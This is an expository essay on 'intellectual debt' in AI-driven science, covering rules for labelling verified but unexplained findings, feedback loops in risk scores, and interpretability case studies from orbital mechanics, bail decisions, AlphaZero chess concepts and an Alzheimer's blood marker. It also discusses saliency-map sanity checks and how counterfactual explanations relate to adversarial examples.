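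A more urgent objection is that people will die if science slows down. If AI could find a cure years sooner, it seems wrong to make patients wait until humans understand it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that nobody has to wait. Their proposal governs which results scientists may describe as understood, and doctors can use a treatment that works in trials while research into its mechanism continues, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. Heidari and Mohseni add that relying on something nobody understands also makes people less able to foresee and correct its effects. They concede that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be used to find new ones.

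Another objection is that everyone already depends on experts, so trusting a machine may seem no different. A patient who trusts a cardiologist doesn't understand the heart either. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the cardiologist does understand it, and that other people can question her reasons and hold her responsible. When no human understands a machine's answer, the whole community lacks that understanding, not just the patient. For the same reason, a patient who takes a drug that experts can explain adds nothing to what Zittrain calls intellectual debt. The reply shows why mistakes are harder to repair when nobody understands the answer, but it doesn't show that the machine is less likely to be right.

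### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose a compromise in which people may use results before they understand them, but keep track of which ones those are. A verified finding is one that people have checked by accepted methods, such as replication or a formal proof. It becomes an understood finding once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. For example, if several proof checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians couldn't yet understand, the hypothesis would be a verified finding but not an understood one.

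They propose four rules for managing the gap:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that depends on a result nobody understands should say so.
- Funders and universities should pay for and reward the work of explaining such results.
- That work should start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many others depend on, or that affect what people decide to pursue.

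The rules would supply many of the entries for Zittrain's balance sheet. In an emergency, they allow researchers to hand the whole investigation to AI and leave the explanation until later. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree through a democratic process. The researchers would also have to disclose what they had done and prioritize the results for later explanation.

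A drug is the easier test of the rules. Suppose an AI system proposes a new heart drug, and in a trial 100 of 1,000 patients who take it die, compared with 150 of 1,000 who take a placebo. Under the rules, doctors can prescribe it at once with the label "verified but not understood". If the trial included only adults, anyone who writes a guideline extending the drug to children must state that the guideline depends on an unexplained result, so readers will know that no theory supports the extension. Funders should also give explaining a drug that millions of people take for life priority over explaining a rarely used ointment. The rules work well here because prescribing a heart drug to one patient doesn't normally change how it works in the next.

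Acting on a risk score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital uses a score to find the 1,000 discharged patients most likely to be readmitted within a month. Without help, 400 of them would return, but nurses visit all 1,000 and only 200 do. Among the next 1,000 patients, who get no visits, 250 return. If engineers retrain the model on these records but leave out the visits, it will rate the first group as safer than the second, and the nurses will visit the second group instead. If their visits halve the risk there too, 125 of that group will return, but so will 400 of the first. That makes 525 readmissions instead of 450, even though each version of the score was accurate for the records it was trained on.

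The opposite effect is harder to notice. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and police detect 5% of them where they patrol heavily and 1% elsewhere. The records show 50 offences in the heavily patrolled district and 10 in the other. Police who follow a score trained on these records patrol the first district heavily again, and the next year's records again show 50 and 10. Independent researchers who repeated the analysis on the new records would confirm the result. The score could therefore be labelled "verified" even though it mostly measures where police have patrolled.

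The four rules don't prevent this, because they rely on a verified finding staying verified when people use it. The label would also need to state what people were doing when they collected the evidence, such as which patients the nurses visited or where the police patrolled. Researchers would then have to repeat the check whenever that changed, ideally with some visits or patrols assigned at random so that the score didn't determine the evidence used to check it. Heidari and Mohseni's priority rule would place such a score among the first to be explained, since its failures are harmful. The most useful explanation here is also easy to find, because people can see without deciphering the network that visits keep patients out of hospital, or that police find more offences where they look for them.

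## Repaying the debt: turning a machine's regularity into human knowledge

To find out why a drug works, researchers have to study the body. When a trained model makes a prediction that nobody can explain, they can also study the model, which has captured the regularity in some form and which they can experiment on as often as they like. In this way, researchers have recovered a law of physics, identified a cue that may influence judges, taught new ideas to chess champions and proposed a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease.

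### A formula for gravity

An explanation is easiest to check when people already know the right answer. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tried to recover Newton's law of gravity from the movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network on 30 years of NASA data and held back the next three years.

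For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network calculates something like a force from their relative position. It adds up the forces on each body and divides the sum by a number that stands for the body's mass. Without being given the true masses, training adjusted these numbers along with the network's weights until the calculated accelerations roughly matched the real ones.

The trained network predicted orbits well for a few months before drifting off course, but its weights did not reveal a law. The researchers looked for one using symbolic regression, an automatic search through possible formulas. The program built formulas by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the inputs, and compared the results with the network's forces at 500 points. It scored each formula by how much it reduced the error per unit of added complexity. Suppose a formula with 10 symbols has an error of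 0.5, one with 13 has an error of 0.05, and one with 17 has an error of 0.049. Going from 10 to 13 symbols reduces the error by 0.15 per symbol, but going from 13 to 17 reduces it by only 0.00025 per symbol, so the program would favour the formula with 13.

Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the highest score was

**F** = −*G* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × **r** / *r*³,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies, **r** is an arrow of that length from one to the other, and *G* is a constant. Since the arrow's length is *r*, the force weakens with the square of the distance, as Newton said.

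The formula predicted the three held-back years more accurately than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula described the planets more accurately because it left out the network's mistakes. Yampolskiy's argument that shortening an explanation makes it less accurate held here only for the formula as a description of the network.

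Lemos and colleagues gave the search a lot of help by building Newton's second and third laws into the network and choosing coordinates that suit a force between two bodies. They acknowledge that the method needs this kind of prior knowledge, and recommend treating its formulas as candidates for further experiments. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, reports that an earlier version of the method also found a new formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. But the data came from a simulation, so astronomers would still have to check whether real dark matter follows the formula.

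Even a correct formula leaves something unexplained. Newton could not say why masses attract each other. His law also gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and nobody knew why until Einstein produced a different theory of gravity in 1915.

### A cue that nobody had named

Symbolic regression works best when the inputs are quantities people already understand, such as distances. People would learn very little from a formula made of pixel values. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found a way to get an explanation in words from a network that takes photographs as input.

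They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. The researchers trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the police photograph alone. It was not trained to predict who would commit a crime. Its AUC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

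The network had evidently detected something in the faces, but known factors explained only about 22% of the variation in its predictions. These factors included age, sex, race, skin colour, people's guesses about whom a judge would jail, and traits psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

The heat map that the researchers made for a network that estimates age didn't help, because it highlighted almost the entire face. Even a more selective map would not have shown how a face would have to change to alter the prediction.

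Ludwig and Mullainathan altered the faces instead. Changing pixels to raise the prediction soon produces an image that doesn't look like a face, so they trained another network to generate realistic police photographs and searched only among the faces it could produce. This gave them pairs of similar faces with very different predictions, such as a 13% chance of jail for one face and 41% for the other.

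The researchers paid 54 other people to interpret the pairs, because they might have seen whatever they expected to see if they had done it themselves. Each person looked at 50 pairs, guessing which face had the higher prediction and then learning the answer. These people began at about chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in how well groomed the person looked.

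To check this, 343 other people rated 32,881 real police photographs for grooming. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for better-groomed defendants, and judges had jailed them less often. The researchers then trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants who looked equally well groomed, and repeated the procedure. About 22% of the new comments mentioned a heavier or fuller face, and defendants with such faces were also released more often. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. Defendants one standard deviation above average for grooming were about 2.0 percentage points less likely to go to jail, and those one standard deviation above average for facial fullness were 2.8 points less likely.

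The procedure had already passed a test on a familiar cue. When the researchers altered faces to look older, without saying what they had changed, people chose the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Well-groomed defendants may differ in other ways, so none of this proves that grooming affects judges' decisions. In a further experiment, volunteers acted as judges, using criminal records and faces that the researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. This is good evidence of a causal effect on the volunteers, but real judges may behave differently.

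With the known factors alone, people could explain 22% of the network's predictions. Adding the two new cues raised that to 27%. Some of the rest may be noise. But Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, because people have to recognise the difference and put it into words.

### Learning an idea from examples

People can sometimes learn a new idea from examples even if nobody can put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

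AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can still detect many human chess concepts in its network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

Before each move, AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible sequences of moves and chooses one. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, which consists of thousands of numbers for each position, along the chosen sequence and some of the rejected ones. They defined a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. The weights had to give the chosen sequence a higher total than the rejected ones at every step, while using as few of the numbers as possible. If one number was always higher in the chosen sequence, for example, the concept could be a weight on that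 number alone. (Some plans work by avoiding something, and for those the chosen sequence had to have the lower total.)

Many of these concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the patterns of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept only the concepts that were reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.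 At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts survive both stages.

The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. A concept could pass the filter because players know it but rarely get to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

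| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts tested, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were so few players and puzzles. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange moves, although champions look for those anyway. A larger study could have some players study random AlphaZero positions instead, as the earlier version of the program did.

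One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack an enemy piece, and retreated to the grandmaster's square when Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The bishop ended up in the same place, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally regard as a bad trade. White had the advantage after this trade because the pawn had moved, and would otherwise have been losing.

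People can therefore explain why this move works and when it would fail, but what the move has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept is much less clear. The method gives no written description of the concept, though Schut and colleagues tentatively suggest that it involves using tactical threats to gain a long-term advantage. The one grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards, but nobody can yet state the general idea well enough for another player to dispute it.

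### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers are also examining the insides of models trained on biological data. One is Prima Mente's Pleiades, which can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens (small pieces of data) about human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it.

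Goodfire, a company that specialises in explaining AI models, studied how Pleiades makes this prediction and found that fragment lengths mattered most. Its researchers then trained a simple model on those lengths alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the simple model also worked on an independent group of patients, and calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large pretrained model.

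The simple model turns a claim about the inside of a network into one that any laboratory with blood samples can test. Its success with new patients makes it less likely that the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's is a quirk of the original data, but the link could still be an artefact of how the samples were handled. If a blood sample stands for too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled samples from Alzheimer's patients differently from the others, fragment length would predict the disease even if it had nothing to do with the brain. Researchers could test this by handling all the samples in the same way. If the link held up, they would still have to explain it by finding out which cells release the fragments and why the disease changes their length.

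Goodfire describes its work on fragment lengths as a pilot study, and the evidence it reports is statistical. MIT's Picower Institute has announced that another model, FINGERS-7B, identified new markers for the stage of Alzheimer's that can come a decade or more before memory problems. Until somebody explains why such markers are associated with the disease, doctors who use them will take on intellectual debt.

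### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation can look convincing and still have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Most of the heat maps that researchers use to explain image models are saliency maps. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change a map of what the network relies on.

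For a very simple model, the map must depend on the weights. If the output is 3 × *x*₁ + 0.1 × *x*₂, the map should highlight the first input, and swapping the weights should make it highlight the second.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image networks, either all at once, in stages or in a single layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from some methods, including the widely used guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

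*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that some of these maps act like edge detectors. They trace the outlines in an image, so they can look sensible whether or not the network can recognise what the image shows. On a chest X-ray, such a map might outline the lungs and reassure a radiologist, even if the network was relying on a letter in the corner.

Other methods do better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed with the weights for every method it tested that leaves the network's gradients (how much the output responds to small changes) unmodified. But a map that changes with the weights can still be misleading.

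The test can be too strict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The paper also notes that nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. Researchers can get around this by first trying a method on a model when they already know which cue it uses, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with age.

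### Accurate answers that explain nothing

An explanation can also be completely accurate about the model but useless to people. A bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that its program would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations to inform people about automated decisions without revealing how the program works.

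Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding one is the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial example. In both cases, a computer looks for a new input *x*′ that

makes the distance between *x* and *x*′ as small as possible, while *f*(*x*′) = the other answer,

where *x* is the original input and *f* is the model. If *x* is a loan application, the result is advice about income. If *x* is a photograph of a cat, the result may be a photograph that looks exactly the same but that the model labels guacamole.

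Wachter and colleagues knew about this similarity and gave two reasons why adversarial examples don't count as explanations. The first reason was that they usually spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels, whereas a good explanation changes only a few things. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, a change that still explains nothing. The second reason was that altered images don't belong to the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible situation. Browne and Swift answer that altered images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed.

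Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. Income is a concept that a loan applicant can think about, unlike the redness of one pixel. To explain an image network this way, researchers would need to know what its internal quantities stand for. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation that the network would have classified a picture as a car rather than a building if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020, they doubted that researchers could find such meanings reliably. Some neurons had a clear meaning, such as sports balls, but one responded to cats, foxes and cars.

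If Browne and Swift are right, a better search for small changes won't be enough to repay the debt on an image model. The altered pixels of an adversarial example show what would change the network's answer, but nobody learns a principle from them. Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided this problem by searching only among realistic faces, so that people could see what had changed. But if the network also responded to non-robust features, which people usually can't see, this restricted search might have missed them.

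### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An explanation can use meaningful inputs and still be true only of the model. The statement about the applicant's income is true of the bank's program, but it doesn't show that people who earn £45,000 are more likely to repay. Doctors would have learned nothing about COVID-19 from a perfect account of how the COVID-19 network used the letters on X-rays. Explaining a regularity therefore requires evidence about the world as well as the model.

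| Explanation | Evidence that it describes the model | Evidence that it describes the world | What is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's formula | It matches the network's forces | It predicts three more years of orbits | Why masses attract |
| Grooming and a full face | Ratings of both go with the network's predictions | Ratings of both go with judges' decisions | Whether and why they influence judges |
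| A chess concept | An earlier version of AlphaZero learns it from examples | AlphaZero plays far better than any human | What the examples have in common |
| Fragment length | It dominates the predictions of Pleiades | It predicts Alzheimer's in new patients | Why the lengths differ |

An explanation can even improve on the model, as it did with gravity. People could rate how full a face looked without using the network, and their ratings helped to predict judges' decisions even after the researchers had accounted for the network's own prediction. The raters had therefore picked up something that the network had missed. Ratings of grooming added almost nothing in the same test.

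### How fast people can repay

Explaining one regularity can take a lot of work. The grooming ratings alone came to 192,280 judgements, an average of about six for each photograph. The two new cues each added about 2.5 percentage points to the share of the network's predictions that people could explain. At that rate, explaining the remaining 73% would take about 29 more cues, and 5.6 million more judgements if each cue needed as many as grooming did. Later cues would probably add less. Paying people to rate photographs is fairly cheap, but other kinds of expertise are harder to get. The chess study needed four world champions to test 13 concepts.

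Laboratory work is slower still. Goodfire says Prima Mente had thousands of possible markers and had to choose which to test in the laboratory. If a laboratory tested 1,000 markers one at a time and spent three months on each, it would need 250 years. Models also keep producing more findings to check. Goodfire has published predictions for all 4.2 million entries in ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants, in a form meant for people to interpret. At one minute each, one person would need about 39 working years to read them.

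AI systems can speed up much of this work, for instance by searching for formulas or suggesting names for what has changed in a picture. But people still have to check that the explanations are true of the model and the world, and then learn them. If models produce 1,000 new regularities a year and people can explain 100, the backlog grows by 900 a year. If AI made both discovery and explanation ten times faster, the backlog would grow by 9,000 a year. Priority rules like those of Heidari and Mohseni can direct effort to the regularities that matter most, but they won't stop the backlog from growing.

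These figures count every regularity as a separate debt, but one explanation can account for many regularities. Newton's formula covers all 465 pairs of bodies in the data, as well as planets around other stars. The discovery of vitamin C resolved all the navy's puzzles about scurvy. Researchers may therefore make more progress by looking for a cause shared by several unexplained predictions than by explaining each one separately. For example, fragments of DNA in the blood also differ in length between people with and without cancer, so research into how dying cells cut up their DNA might help explain markers for both diseases.
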